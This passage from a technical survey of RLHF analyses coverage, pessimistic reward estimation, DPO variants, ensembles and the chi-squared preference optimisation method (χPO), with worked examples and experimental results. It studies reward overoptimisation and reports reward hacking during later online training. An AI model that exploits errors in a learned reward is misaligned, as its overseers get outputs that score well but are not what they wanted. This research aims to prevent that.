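Everything so far assumes that each response has a reward and that the difference in rewards determines the preference. Real preferences can be cyclic, with y₁ beating y₂, y₂ beating y₃ and y₃ beating y₁, so that no such reward exists. A common goal then is the minimax winner, the policy whose lowest win rate against any rival is as high as possible. If the class contains all policies, the minimax winner wins at least half the time against every rival.

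Huang and colleagues prove that covering the minimax winner is not enough to find it, or even to get close. In their construction, π_ref gives y₁ and y₂ with probability 1/2 each, so it never gives y₃ or y₄. The responses y₁, y₂ and y₃ tie with one another. Two sets of true preferences are possible, and they differ only in the results against y₄.

| Comparison | First possibility | Second possibility |
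|---|---|---|
| y₁ against y₄ | Tie | y₄ always wins |
| y₂ against y₄ | y₄ always wins | Tie |
| y₃ against y₄ | y₃ always wins | y₄ always wins |

The policy that always answers y₁ is a minimax winner under the first possibility, and the policy that always answers y₂ is one under the second. Both policies have a uniform coverage coefficient of 2. But the data contain no comparison with y₄, so the two possibilities can't be distinguished, however many labels are collected. A policy that alternates between y₁ and y₂ loses to y₄ 75% of the time under both. The best compromise answers y₂ half the time and y₃ and y₄ a quarter of the time each, and under either possibility some other policy beats it 62.5% of the time.

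This problem would not arise if preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, because the tie between y₁ and y₂ would mean that they had equal rewards and would do equally well against y₄. Competing with a comparator would then require knowing only its reward and the learned policy's. Without a reward, a response's results against familiar rivals don't determine its results against an unfamiliar one, and a minimax winner must not lose to any rival. The impossibility is specific to the goal of finding a minimax winner. A policy that only has to do as well as π_ref could answer y₁ in the example and tie.

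The data must therefore cover the rivals as well. One sufficient condition is that the data cover every pair of responses in which one comes from the minimax winner and the other from any policy. Huang and colleagues take this condition from a 2022 paper by Cui and Du on two-player games. They prove a guarantee under a weaker condition, using an algorithm that repeatedly trains a policy against its own earlier versions. It is enough that, whatever policy the algorithm returns, some well-covered rival does nearly as well against it as the best rival does. The data can then cover other rivals poorly, because including them would hardly change the policy's worst-case result.

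## Pessimistic reward estimation

A short argument shows why a pessimistic method needs the data to cover only the comparator. Fix a baseline policy b and let Δ(π) = E_π[r*] − E_b[r*] be the true lead of a policy π over it. Suppose we can compute a score L(π) that never exceeds Δ(π) for any policy, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest score. Then, for any comparator π*,

Δ(π*) − Δ(π̂) ≤ Δ(π*) − L(π̂) ≤ Δ(π*) − L(π*).

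The first step holds because L(π̂) is at most Δ(π̂), and the second because no policy scores higher than π̂. The left-hand side is the regret, since the baseline's reward cancels. The right-hand side is how much the score underestimates the comparator. The bound does not include overestimation of the learned policy, which caused all the regret in the example with responses A to D.

The change-of-measure inequality supplies one such score. With π_ref as the baseline, the error in a policy's learned lead is at most √((C^π − 1)·ε²), so we can subtract that amount from the learned lead. The result undervalues the comparator by at most twice the amount, and

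regret ≤ 2·√((C^π* − 1)·ε²).

(Since C^π − 1 is twice the chi-squared divergence, a penalty on that divergence is an implicit form of pessimism.)

The bound holds for every comparator at once, because the method doesn't use π*. The learned policy also does at least as well as the baseline, because the baseline's score and true lead are both zero. Both guarantees require the lower bound to be correct, which a finite sample can make likely but not certain.

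Pessimism does not help find good responses that the data contain no information about. In the example with responses A to D, suppose that neither B nor C appears in the comparisons, so that both candidate rewards fit the data equally well. Always answering A beats π_ref by about 0.25 under both candidates. Always answering B beats π_ref by 0.75 under one candidate and falls short of it by 0.25 under the other, so its score is −0.25, and the score for C is the same. A pessimistic method that chooses among these three policies therefore answers A, and it has no regret against always answering A. But B is the best response, with a true reward of 1, so the method's regret against always answering B is 1/2.

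### Linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work this out for a reward that is linear in d known features, r*(x,y) = ⟨θ*, φ(x,y)⟩. Maximum likelihood gives estimated weights θ̂. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie in the ellipsoid

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂) ≤ f²,

where Σ again records how much the compared pairs differ in each direction of feature space. The radius f is of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n)/γ, and γ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible reward gaps. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where compared pairs often differ and long in directions where they seldom do. (If Σ has no inverse, Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it.)

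Let v be the average difference in features between a policy and the baseline. The policy's lead is ⟨θ, v⟩, and its lowest value over the ellipsoid is

⟨θ̂, v⟩ − f·√(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v).

By Cauchy–Schwarz, weights in the ellipsoid can lower the lead by at most the second term, and some lower it by exactly that much. The square root is the coefficient C_lin, so the pessimistic score is the learned lead minus f·C_lin. The general argument then bounds regret by 2f times the comparator's C_lin. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee regret below a constant times C_lin·√(d/n) on all problems of this kind, so the rate is the best possible in d, n and coverage.

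They contrast this with plain maximum likelihood in an example with four responses, a₁ to a₄. Two features matter, and their true weights are −1 and 0.1. All but one of the n comparisons are between a₁ and a₂, and the remaining one is between a₂ and a₃. The true reward of a₂ is 1 lower than that of a₃, but a₂ still wins their comparison with probability 27%. When it does, maximum likelihood gives the first feature the largest weight that the assumed limit allows, about 1.36.

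The table shows this case for n = 10,000, assuming the second weight is estimated correctly. The radius is 0.05 for illustration, and the baseline always answers a₃.

| Response | Features | True reward | Learned reward | Penalty | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 5.00 | −3.54 |
| a₂ | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 5.00 | −3.64 |
| a₃ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
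| a₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The maximum-likelihood policy chooses a₁, with a regret of 1. More comparisons between a₁ and a₂ provide no information about the first weight, so the expected regret stays near 0.27 however large n becomes. The pessimistic policy chooses a₄, the best response, even though no rater has seen it. The features of a₄ differ from those of a₃ exactly as those of a₁ differ from those of a₂, and the data determine the reward associated with that difference well.

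With 1,000 comparisons, the radius would be about 0.16 and the score of a₄ would be −0.06. The pessimistic policy would then answer a₃ and lose 0.1.

### The choice of baseline

Without a baseline, pessimism would penalize uncertainty about the shift that comparisons cannot detect. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0), compared only with each other. Both have the same first feature, so the data don't determine its weight, and the penalty on either response alone is unlimited. If the second response is the baseline, the first feature cancels and the penalty on the first response is f.

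Subtracting a constant vector from the features can completely change the pessimistic policy. Zhu and colleagues write that it doesn't change the induced policy, which is true of a policy that maximises the learned reward. As a rule of thumb, they recommend subtracting the feature vector that is most common in the data. In the example with four responses, that is the vector of a₂, which appears in every comparison. The pessimistic scores relative to a₂ are 0.05 for a₁, 0 for a₂, −6.36 for a₃ and −6.26 for a₄, so the method chooses a₁, just as maximum likelihood did. It would usually choose a₁ even if a₃ had won the single comparison, in which case maximum likelihood would have avoided a₁. The expected regret with this baseline is about 1, worse than the 0.27 without pessimism.

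The theorems still hold, but the bound on regret against the comparator a₄ is useless because a₄ has a C_lin of 100 relative to the baseline a₂. The response a₁ is slightly better than a₂. A single comparison connects the pair a₁ and a₂ with the pair a₃ and a₄, which is too little data to show which pair is better, so the baseline determines which pair the method stays with. The success of pessimism in this example therefore depends on the baseline happening to be close to the best response.

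When raters compare independent draws from π_ref, π_ref is a natural baseline, because any policy with a small C^π then also has a small C_lin.

### Sets of plausible rewards

An ellipsoid is the right shape only for linear rewards. If the reward is a nonlinear function of the weights, the error bound that Zhu and colleagues can prove contains a term that does not vanish as n grows. Zhan and colleagues avoid the problem by defining plausibility through the likelihood, for any class ℛ of rewards. Their confidence set contains every r in ℛ whose log-likelihood is within ζ of the maximum, where ζ is a constant times log(|ℛ|/δ) for a finite class. The learned policy maximises

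min over r in the set of (E_π[r] − E_b[r]).

If ℛ contains the true reward, then with high probability the set does too, and the minimum is a valid lower bound on the policy's lead. Every reward in the set also has a small error on the compared pairs. By the definition of C_r, none of them can undervalue the comparator by more than C_r times that error. Up to constants, this gives

regret ≤ C_r · κ · √(log(|ℛ|/δ)/n),

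where κ = 1/γ under the Bradley–Terry model.

The maximum over policies is hard to compute because the worst reward in the set may change each time training changes the policy. Finding it means searching over neural networks subject to a constraint on how well they fit the data. Zhan and colleagues describe this step as computationally hard in general. They suggest replacing the constraint with a penalty on rewards that fit the data badly, so that the search can include any reward in ℛ.

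Even the linear score, which has an explicit formula, is awkward to optimise. Its penalty depends on the policy's features averaged over all prompts, so we can't choose the response to each prompt separately. Xiong and colleagues instead subtract an uncertainty bonus from each response's reward,

r̂(x,y) − f·√((φ(x,y) − b_φ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x,y) − b_φ)),

where b_φ is a fixed baseline vector of features. Standard KL-penalised training can then use the adjusted reward. The average of these penalties is never smaller than the penalty on the average features, so the result is still a lower bound, but a more cautious one.

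In the example with responses A to D, a policy that splits its answers evenly between B and C has a true reward of 1/2 under both candidates, so as a policy it is as safe as always answering A. But when responses are judged separately, B and C each have a lowest possible reward of 0, so the method would avoid both.

### DPO with a supervised loss

A KL penalty can turn the adversarial problem into a simple training loss. Take π_ref as the baseline, and let loss(r) be the average negative log-likelihood of the comparisons. The penalised problem is

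max over π, min over r, of E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + loss(r)/α,

where α sets the degree of pessimism. Suppose we may swap the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed r, the best policy is then the closed form π_r from KL-penalised training, and the maximum of E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) is β·E_x[log Z(x)]. The same closed form gives

E_ref[r] = β·E_ref[log(π_r/π_ref)] + β·E_x[log Z(x)].

The terms with Z cancel on subtraction. Multiplying by α and dropping a constant leaves

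loss(r) − αβ·E_ref[log π_r(y|x)],

to minimise over r, or equivalently over the policies π_r. The first term is the DPO loss. The second is the loss of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on responses from π_ref. Huang and colleagues call the combination DPO+SFT and attribute it to three 2024 papers, by Liu, Cen, Fisch and their colleagues. Up to a constant, the supervised term is αβ·KL(π_ref‖π_r), so the method amounts to DPO with a forward KL penalty.

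The weak step in the argument is swapping the maximum over policies with the minimum over rewards. With the maximum outside, the adversary chooses the worst reward for a given policy, whereas with the minimum outside, the reward is fixed first and the policy is then chosen to maximize it. The two orders have the same value under convexity conditions, which might require, for instance, that the reward class contain the average of any two of its members. Huang and colleagues object that language models do not meet the convexity conditions on which the existing guarantees rely, and they prove that without convexity the method does not achieve a single-policy guarantee.

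The example with responses A to D shows what convexity contributes. Let β = 0.05, and suppose again that neither B nor C appears in the data. The first candidate's policy answers B 96% of the time, and the second's answers C 96% of the time. Their DPO losses are equal, and so are their supervised losses, because π_ref gives B and C equally often. The method therefore does not favor the right candidate at any value of α.

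If the class also contains the average of the two candidates, the method selects it. The average gives A, B and C the same reward of 1/2, and its policy answers A 99.8% of the time. It fits the comparisons as well as either candidate does, and its supervised loss is 3.1 nats lower. A neural network that can represent two reward functions may be unable to represent their average, and training may then find no such compromise.

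### Fine-tuning the reward model to be pessimistic

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* keeps a separate reward model and makes the model itself pessimistic, by a method called PET. It limits the policies to best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from a base policy and returns the one with the highest reward. The adversarial problem is

min over r, max over best-of-n policies π, of E_π[r] − E_ref[r] + (weight)·loss(r).

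The inner maximum needs no training, because choosing the response with the highest r maximizes r over any n responses from the base policy. Each step of PET therefore samples 64 responses to a prompt, takes the one the current reward model scores highest, and lowers its score relative to a response from the reference policy. The loss on the comparisons keeps the reward model consistent with the data.

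The paper's theorem bounds regret against any best-of-n policy that the data cover, but its proof relies on an unstated condition. The proof assumes that the fitted reward is the worst one for the final policy. The objective instead selects the reward that minimizes the loss plus the lead of that reward's own best-of-n policy, measured under the same reward. These two rewards can differ unless a condition such as convexity holds. In the example with responses A to D, when B and C are missing from the data, the objective has the same value for both candidates and may return the wrong one.

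#### Results with and without a KL penalty

The main experiments used the TL;DR summarisation data and Pythia models with 1 billion parameters. Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct judged the summaries against human-written ones. The table gives the results of training with PPO.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL from the reference policy, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
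| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The two runs without a KL penalty differ by more than 33 points, far too much to plausibly come from the choice of judge or ordinary sampling noise. This difference supports the claim that, in this setting, a policy can move far from π_ref without its quality collapsing.

The evidence that dropping the penalty improves the policy is much weaker. The best pessimistic run beat the best ordinary run by 0.6 points, and the paper gives no error bars for the table. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred the pessimistic run's summaries to those of six other methods between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time, so at least one method did about as well. The pessimistic policy also moved twelve times as far from π_ref, in nats, with almost the same win rate. Developers may want the KL penalty to preserve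 variety in the outputs too, as Rafailov and colleagues suggest, and a win rate wouldn't show a loss of variety.

The theorem also does not explain the result. A best-of-64 policy has a coverage coefficient of at most 64, because it gives no response more than 64 times as often as its base policy does. A KL divergence of 114 nats implies a coefficient of at least e^114, or about 10^49. If the pessimistic reward stays accurate that far away, it must be because the model generalises well, which density ratios do not measure.

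The best-of-n results suggest that PET does more than guard against distant responses:

| Number of samples, n | Win rate, ordinary reward | Win rate, pessimistic reward |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |

Win rates under the ordinary reward did not fall as n increased, so there is no sign of overoptimisation in this range. The pessimistic reward's advantage was largest at n = 16, where the policy is closest to its base. If the method only corrected errors far from the data, its advantage should be smallest there. One possible explanation is that lowering the scores of highly rated samples also corrects errors on fairly typical responses.

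The task in a second experiment was to continue film reviews with positive sentiment. The true reward was available because the classifier that measured sentiment had also produced the preference labels. PET followed by PPO without a KL penalty scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for PPO with a penalty. This is better evidence of a gain in true reward, but the score measures only sentiment, so positive text that was otherwise poor would still score well.

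The paper also tested Liu and colleagues' version of DPO with a supervised loss. It did worse than plain DPO on both tasks, with a win rate of 34.0% versus 38.8% on summaries and a score of 93.5 versus 95.0 on reviews. These are single results for small models, but they do not support the idea that the supervised loss provides useful pessimism in practice.

### Ensembles and measures of unfamiliarity

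Another approximation is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Developers have combined the scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. If p is the distribution of plausible rewards for a response, its pessimistic reward is

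−β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

The pessimistic reward is the lowest value an adversary can reach by replacing the distribution p with another distribution q, where the value is the average reward under q plus β times the KL divergence of q from p, in nats. It approaches the mean reward under p when β is large and the lowest reward when β is small. Expanding it to second order gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For example, if three reward models score a response at 0.9 and a fourth at 0.1, the mean is 0.7, and the pessimistic reward is 0.63 at β = 1 and 0.24 at β = 0.1.

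The formula is only as reliable as the distribution p. Because of the undetermined shift c(x), two reward models can give very different scores while agreeing about every preference, so one should centre each model's scores for a prompt, for instance on their average over π_ref's responses, before measuring disagreement. Models fitted to the same comparisons may also share errors, such as overrating very long answers, and then their agreement is not evidence of accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

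The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) needs only one reward model. It trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the policy. The prediction error should be small for familiar responses and large for unusual ones, so best-of-n selection uses the learned reward minus a multiple of the squared error. This takes little compute, but the prediction error measures how unfamiliar a response is and has no fixed relation to the size of the reward error. The adjusted reward is therefore not a proven lower bound on the true reward, and the short argument for low regret does not apply.

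### Pessimism when training continues

Confidence sets can also show which new comparisons would be most useful. Zhu and colleagues note that one could ask raters to compare the two responses whose difference in features is covered least well by the existing data. *OPRIDE* (2026) first uses pessimistic values to keep a set of promising policies, then requests a comparison between the two whose values vary most across the plausible rewards. These new labels can reveal the value of responses such as B, which a purely offline method has to avoid.

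Training a policy cautiously offline does not necessarily protect it when it later trains against a learned reward. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that policies trained offline by DPO with a high β suffered more reward hacking during later online training. Its measure of the damage rose from 31.1 at low β to 43.0 at medium β and 145.8 at high β. The paper attributes this to a high β making the policy's outputs less varied and pushing them outside the reward model's training distribution. But the measured distance from that distribution fell slightly as β rose, from about 0.175 to 0.163, which contradicts the second part of that explanation. The experiment varied the strength of a KL penalty and did not use lower bounds on the reward, so it is evidence against relying on a cautious starting policy, not against pessimistic reward estimates.

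## Replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty

The pessimistic score built from density ratios subtracts √((C^π − 1)·ε²) from a policy's learned lead over π_ref. The square root is awkward in training. C^π is an average over all prompts, so its square root makes the best response to one prompt depend on the policy's behaviour on the others. Huang and colleagues penalise C^π itself instead. In the simplest version of their method, the new policy maximises

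E_π[r̂(x,y)] − β · D_χ²(π‖π_ref),

where D_χ²(π‖π_ref) = (C^π − 1)/2 is the chi-squared divergence. This is the usual RLHF objective with a different divergence, and it splits into a separate problem for each prompt.

Huang and colleagues say they were inspired by a 2024 paper by Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins. That paper used a penalty similar to the average of 1/π_ref under π. This penalty is unsuitable for language models because the average equals the number of possible responses even when π = π_ref, whereas C^π is then 1.

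### How the penalty offsets overestimation

A square is never negative, so for any β > 0,

√((C^π − 1)·ε²) ≤ (β/2)·(C^π − 1) + ε²/(2β).

The left-hand side is the most that the learned reward can overestimate a policy's lead over π_ref. The first term on the right is the chi-squared penalty, so after we subtract it, the learned lead can exceed the true lead by at most ε²/(2β), whichever policy training returns. For ε² = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this bound is 0.005. With the same values, the learned reward could overestimate the lead of a policy with C^π = 1,001 by as much as 1, but the policy's penalty would be 50.

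A KL penalty does not have this property, because the KL divergence is at most log C^π, which grows much more slowly than the square root of C^π. For a policy with a coverage coefficient of e^20 and the same ε² and β, the change-of-measure bound allows an error of about 700, while the KL penalty is at most 2.

The learned lead minus the penalty and minus ε²/(2β) is thus a valid pessimistic score. The last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy scores highest, and training can ignore it. The general argument for pessimistic scores then gives, for any comparator π*,

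regret ≤ √((C^π* − 1)·ε²) + (β/2)·(C^π* − 1) + ε²/(2β).

The first term is the statistical error in the comparator's learned lead. The second is the bias from penalising the comparator for differing from π_ref. The third is the overoptimisation error, the part of the overestimate of the learned policy's reward that the penalty does not offset. The learned policy's coverage coefficient does not appear in any of the three terms.

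Increasing β raises the bias and lowers the overoptimisation error. The table shows the trade-off for ε² = 0.001 and a comparator with C^π* = 11.

| β | Statistical error | Bias | Overoptimisation error | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.605 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.605 |

The best choice is β = ε/√(C^π* − 1), which gives a bound of 2·√((C^π* − 1)·ε²). With this β, the simpler penalty has the same guarantee as subtracting the square root directly.

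### Linear instead of exponential reweighting

The KL and chi-squared penalties differ in how quickly they increase as a response gains probability. This rate depends on the density ratio w = π/π_ref. It is β·log w plus a constant for the KL penalty, and β·w plus a constant for the chi-squared penalty. Increasing w from 1,000 to 2,000 therefore raises the rate by 0.69β under KL and by 1,000β under chi-squared.

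At the optimum, the reward minus the marginal cost is the same for every response that the policy uses. For the chi-squared penalty this gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max(0, (r̂(x,y) − λ(x))/β),

where λ(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. The policy reweights responses linearly in their learned reward and drops those whose reward is below λ(x). (Huang, Block and colleagues use the same kind of reweighting to select responses at inference, without training a new policy.)

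The linear form limits the density ratio w. The average of w under π_ref is 1, so some response to each prompt has a ratio of at most 1. If learned rewards span a range R, no other response's ratio can be more than R/β above that one. The ratio is therefore at most 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) for the KL penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

This cap means that π_ref covers every policy the method could return, but that coverage alone does not explain the guarantee. Inserting the cap into the bound for all-policy coverage gives a regret bound that shrinks only like n^(−1/3) in the number of comparisons n, even with the best β, whereas the cancellation argument gives n^(−1/2).

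### Turning the penalty into a loss for the policy

DPO avoids a separate reward model by reading the reward off the policy, and Huang and colleagues do the same for their penalty. They start from a 2023 result by Chaoqi Wang and colleagues about penalties of the form β·E_ref[f(w)], where f is a convex function. If the optimal policy gives every response positive probability, then

r(x,y) = β·f′(w(x,y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

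For the KL divergence, f(w) = w·log w and f′(w) is log w plus a constant, which leads to DPO. For the chi-squared divergence, f(w) = (w − 1)²/2 and f′(w) = w − 1. The chi-squared policy gives probability zero to any response whose reward is below λ(x). Lowering such a reward further leaves the policy unchanged, so the policy does not determine the reward. The DPO derivation therefore does not justify simply replacing log w with w in the loss.

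Huang and colleagues therefore keep the KL penalty and add the chi-squared penalty to it. The derivative becomes w + log w, up to a constant. It falls to minus infinity as w approaches zero, so the optimal policy never drops a response completely. Writing φ(z) = z + log z, the loss of their method, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), is

−E[ log σ( clip( β·φ(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·φ(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ) ],

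where clip cuts the difference off at ±2R_max. Without the clipping, χPO differs from DPO only in using z + log z in place of log z. The KL term can have any positive weight up to 1 relative to the chi-squared term, because its only role is to keep the probabilities positive.

Like a DPO policy, a χPO policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, here β·φ(π/π_ref) with the mixed penalty. The cancellation argument therefore still applies. Let Π be the class of policies, assumed finite, and let V_max again be the largest reward difference that the class can express. Define

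s² = V_max² · e^(4·R_max) · log(|Π|/δ) / n,

which takes the place of ε². Huang and colleagues prove that, up to constants and with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≲ √(C^π*·s²) + β·C^π* + s²/β

for every comparator π* at once. Choosing β = s/√C^π* reduces the bound to √(C^π*·s²), so the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the comparator's coverage coefficient. (Their proof bounds the comparator's KL divergence by its chi-squared divergence. This fails for the policy that always answers A in the four-response example, where the two are 0.69 and 0.5. The correct inequality, KL ≤ 2·D_χ², changes only the constants.)

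#### The need for bounded implicit rewards

The dependence on V_max matters because the χPO loss, like DPO's, depends only on the responses that were compared, so it does not directly penalise a policy for giving other responses. Suppose that, for some prompt, π_ref gives y₁ and y₂ almost half the time each and y₃ with probability 10^−20, that y₁'s reward is 1 higher than y₂'s, and that β = 1. A policy that gives y₁ 12% of the time, y₂ 5% and y₃ 83% has the right implicit reward difference between y₁ and y₂, so it fits their comparisons as well as the optimal policy does.

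The theorem is still correct, because this policy's implicit reward for y₃ is about 8 × 10^19, so any class that contains the policy has a V_max at least that large and the bound is useless. Under DPO, a policy that gives y₃ 83% of the time has an implicit reward of only about 46 for it. Bounding the implicit rewards therefore excludes large density ratios much more effectively in χPO than in DPO.

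The bound must still be imposed, and clipping inside the loss is not enough, because it affects only the compared pairs and so doesn't exclude the policy in the example. In principle, one could discard any policy with an implicit reward difference above 2R_max, since the optimal policy has none that large. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impractical because it requires checking every pair of responses.

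They also analyse a two-stage version, χ²-RLHF, which avoids the problem. It fits an ordinary reward model with bounded rewards and then trains a policy against it with the explicit penalty

β · E_π[π/(π_ref + η·π)].

The small constant η keeps the average below 1/η. Without η, a few prompts with very large density ratios could dominate the penalty when developers estimate it from a sample. The guarantee has the same three terms with R_max in place of V_max, plus one term for the limited number of unlabelled prompts and one for imperfect optimisation.

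### The four-response example with both penalties

In the example with responses A to D, if n = 100, π_ref gives A with probability 0.5, B and C with probability 0.005 each, and D with probability 0.49. Suppose again that neither B nor C appears in the comparisons and that the fit returns the wrong candidate. The learned rewards of A, B, C and D are then 1/2, 0, 1 and 0, while the true rewards of B and C are 1 and 0. The table gives the exact optimal policies at β = 0.1.

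| Policy | A | B | C | D | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 49% | 0.255 |
| KL penalty | 40% | 0.003% | 60% | 0.3% | 0.20 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 96.5% | 0 | 3.5% | 0 | 0.48 |
| Both penalties, as in χPO | 93% | 0.04% | 2.9% | 3.7% | 0.47 |

The KL policy is worse than π_ref, while the other two come close to the 0.5 that always answering A would earn. The KL policy also makes both responses in the dataset, A and D, less likely than they were under π_ref, and shifts that probability to a response that no rater saw. Huang and colleagues connect this drop with reports that DPO often lowers the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses.

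The chi-squared policy is also much less sensitive to β:

| β | C under the KL penalty | True reward | C under the chi-squared penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.42 | 2.2% | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.20 | 3.5% | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 0.002 | 5.9% | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | Nearly 100% | 0.00 | 26% | 0.37 |

The chi-squared penalty protects against a wrong learned reward, but it does worse than the KL penalty when the learned reward is right. If the fit had returned the correct candidate at β = 0.1, the KL policy would have answered B 60% of the time and earned 0.80, while the chi-squared policy would have earned 0.52. The KL policy therefore does better on average if the fit is right more than about half the time. In this example, the chi-squared penalty improves the guarantee against a well-covered comparator, but not necessarily the expected reward.

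### A construction in which no KL penalty works well

At β = 0.2 the KL policy scores a fairly good 0.42, so the one-prompt example does not show that every β fails. With the best β for each n, the KL policy's regret against always answering A shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The stronger claim that every β fails depends on a two-prompt construction, which Huang and colleagues give in an appendix.

Each prompt occurs half the time, and π_ref gives responses the same probabilities as before on both. The second prompt has the same rewards as in the original example. On the first prompt, A has a small reward ζ = log 2/(2·log n) and the other responses have reward 0. Both candidate rewards are correct on this prompt. The comparator always answers A.

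A good policy must be cautious on the second prompt and yet respond to a small, genuine reward difference on the first. Under a KL penalty these requirements conflict:

- If β is at most 1/(2·log n), the policy answers C on the second prompt at least about half the time, and its regret stays above a constant.
- If β is larger, the policy answers A on the first prompt at most two-thirds of the time. It loses at least ζ/3 there, or ζ/6 on average over both prompts.

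The KL policy's regret is thus at least of order 1/log n for every β. The regret still goes to zero, but halving this lower bound requires squaring the number of comparisons, n. With the chi-squared penalty, a β of order 1/√n gives regret of at most order 1/√n.

For n = 100, the lowest regret at any β is about 0.057 with the KL penalty and 0.019 with the chi-squared penalty. For n = 1,000,000, the lowest regret with the KL penalty is still about 0.006, while the chi-squared penalty gives about 0.00006 at β = 1/√n = 0.001, a value not tuned to the example. As in the original example, the failure occurs only if neither B nor C appears in the data and the fit then chooses the wrong candidate.

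### The summarisation experiment

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the TL;DR summarisation data, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the summaries for 512 prompts against the reference responses in the dataset. The table shows mean win rates over three random seeds, with standard errors.

| β | Epochs | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% ± 2.1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 |
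| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% ± 0.8 | 56.1% ± 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% ± 0.7 | 48.0% ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% ± 3.9 | 50.6% ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% ± 1.5 | 52.8% ± 2.3 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% ± 0.2 | 51.6% ± 0.8 |

Huang and colleagues regard β = 0.05 with one epoch as the standard setting for DPO, and χPO and DPO are practically tied at that setting. It is also the best setting for each method, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that a well-tuned χPO beats a well-tuned DPO. It does show that χPO is far more robust to a low β and long training, and the gaps at β = 0.005 are much too large to be noise.

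Even this comparison somewhat favours χPO. At the same β, χPO is more strongly regularised because it adds a second penalty to the KL penalty. It also stayed closer to π_ref in KL divergence. The experiment did not include DPO with β above 0.05, which might have degraded less with longer training.

The experiment also used a different method from the one in the theorem. Density ratios for whole responses can be huge. If each of 200 tokens becomes 10% more likely, the ratio is about 190 million. Huang and colleagues found that such ratios could make training unstable, so they used the more general function z^α + γ·log z, with limits on the exponent. For each β, they searched over α ∈ {1/4, 1} and γ ∈ {0.1, 1}, two parameters that DPO does not have.

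Huang and colleagues' list of settings appears to show α = 1, the true chi-squared form, only for β = 0.05 with two epochs. The other five settings used the fourth root of the density ratio, which gives a weaker penalty. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, it allows ratios of up to about 194,000 instead of 21. They expect similar guarantees with slower rates for this form, but do not write out the proof. The results are better evidence for penalties stronger than KL in general than for the chi-squared divergence in particular. In the conference version of the paper, they call the experiments preliminary.

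### Choosing β and other open problems

The best β depends on the in-distribution error s and the comparator's coverage, and developers know neither exactly. If they set β in proportion to s alone, the bound becomes C^π*·s, and the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the coverage coefficient C^π*.

For policies derived from a class of bounded rewards, Huang and colleagues prove that some β achieves the better rate for all comparators at once. Each policy has a true reward and a regret bound tuned to it, and one such β is the one tuned to the policy for which the reward minus the bound is largest. The learned policy then earns at least this difference, so it satisfies the tuned bound for every other comparator too. But finding this policy requires the true rewards, and Huang and colleagues don't know how to choose this β from data.

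The theorem also assumes realisability, which here means that Π contains the optimal policy under the mixed penalty. That policy changes with β, so the assumption does too. When the assumption fails, χPO can fail in the same way as DPO. In Gopalan and colleagues' one-parameter example, where nearly all comparisons are between y₁ and y₃, DPO lowers the average true reward from 1.00 to 0.85, and the χPO loss at β = 1 lowers it to 0.89. The extra penalty makes the drop slightly smaller, but the policy still cannot express the true reward.

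*SquareχPO* (2025) adapts χPO to private and corrupted data. It uses χPO rather than DPO because χPO has a single-policy guarantee. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) has the same goal in the offline setting, which is high true reward without a KL term.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) attributes the greater overoptimisation of offline methods to computing the penalty only on old data. According to the paper, such a penalty regularises the current policy badly, and the problem worsens as the policy moves away from π_ref. The paper proposes reweighting the data by importance sampling. This explanation is compatible with Huang and colleagues', because a penalty can be too weak for large density ratios and can also miss responses outside the dataset, as χPO's does in the example with y₃.

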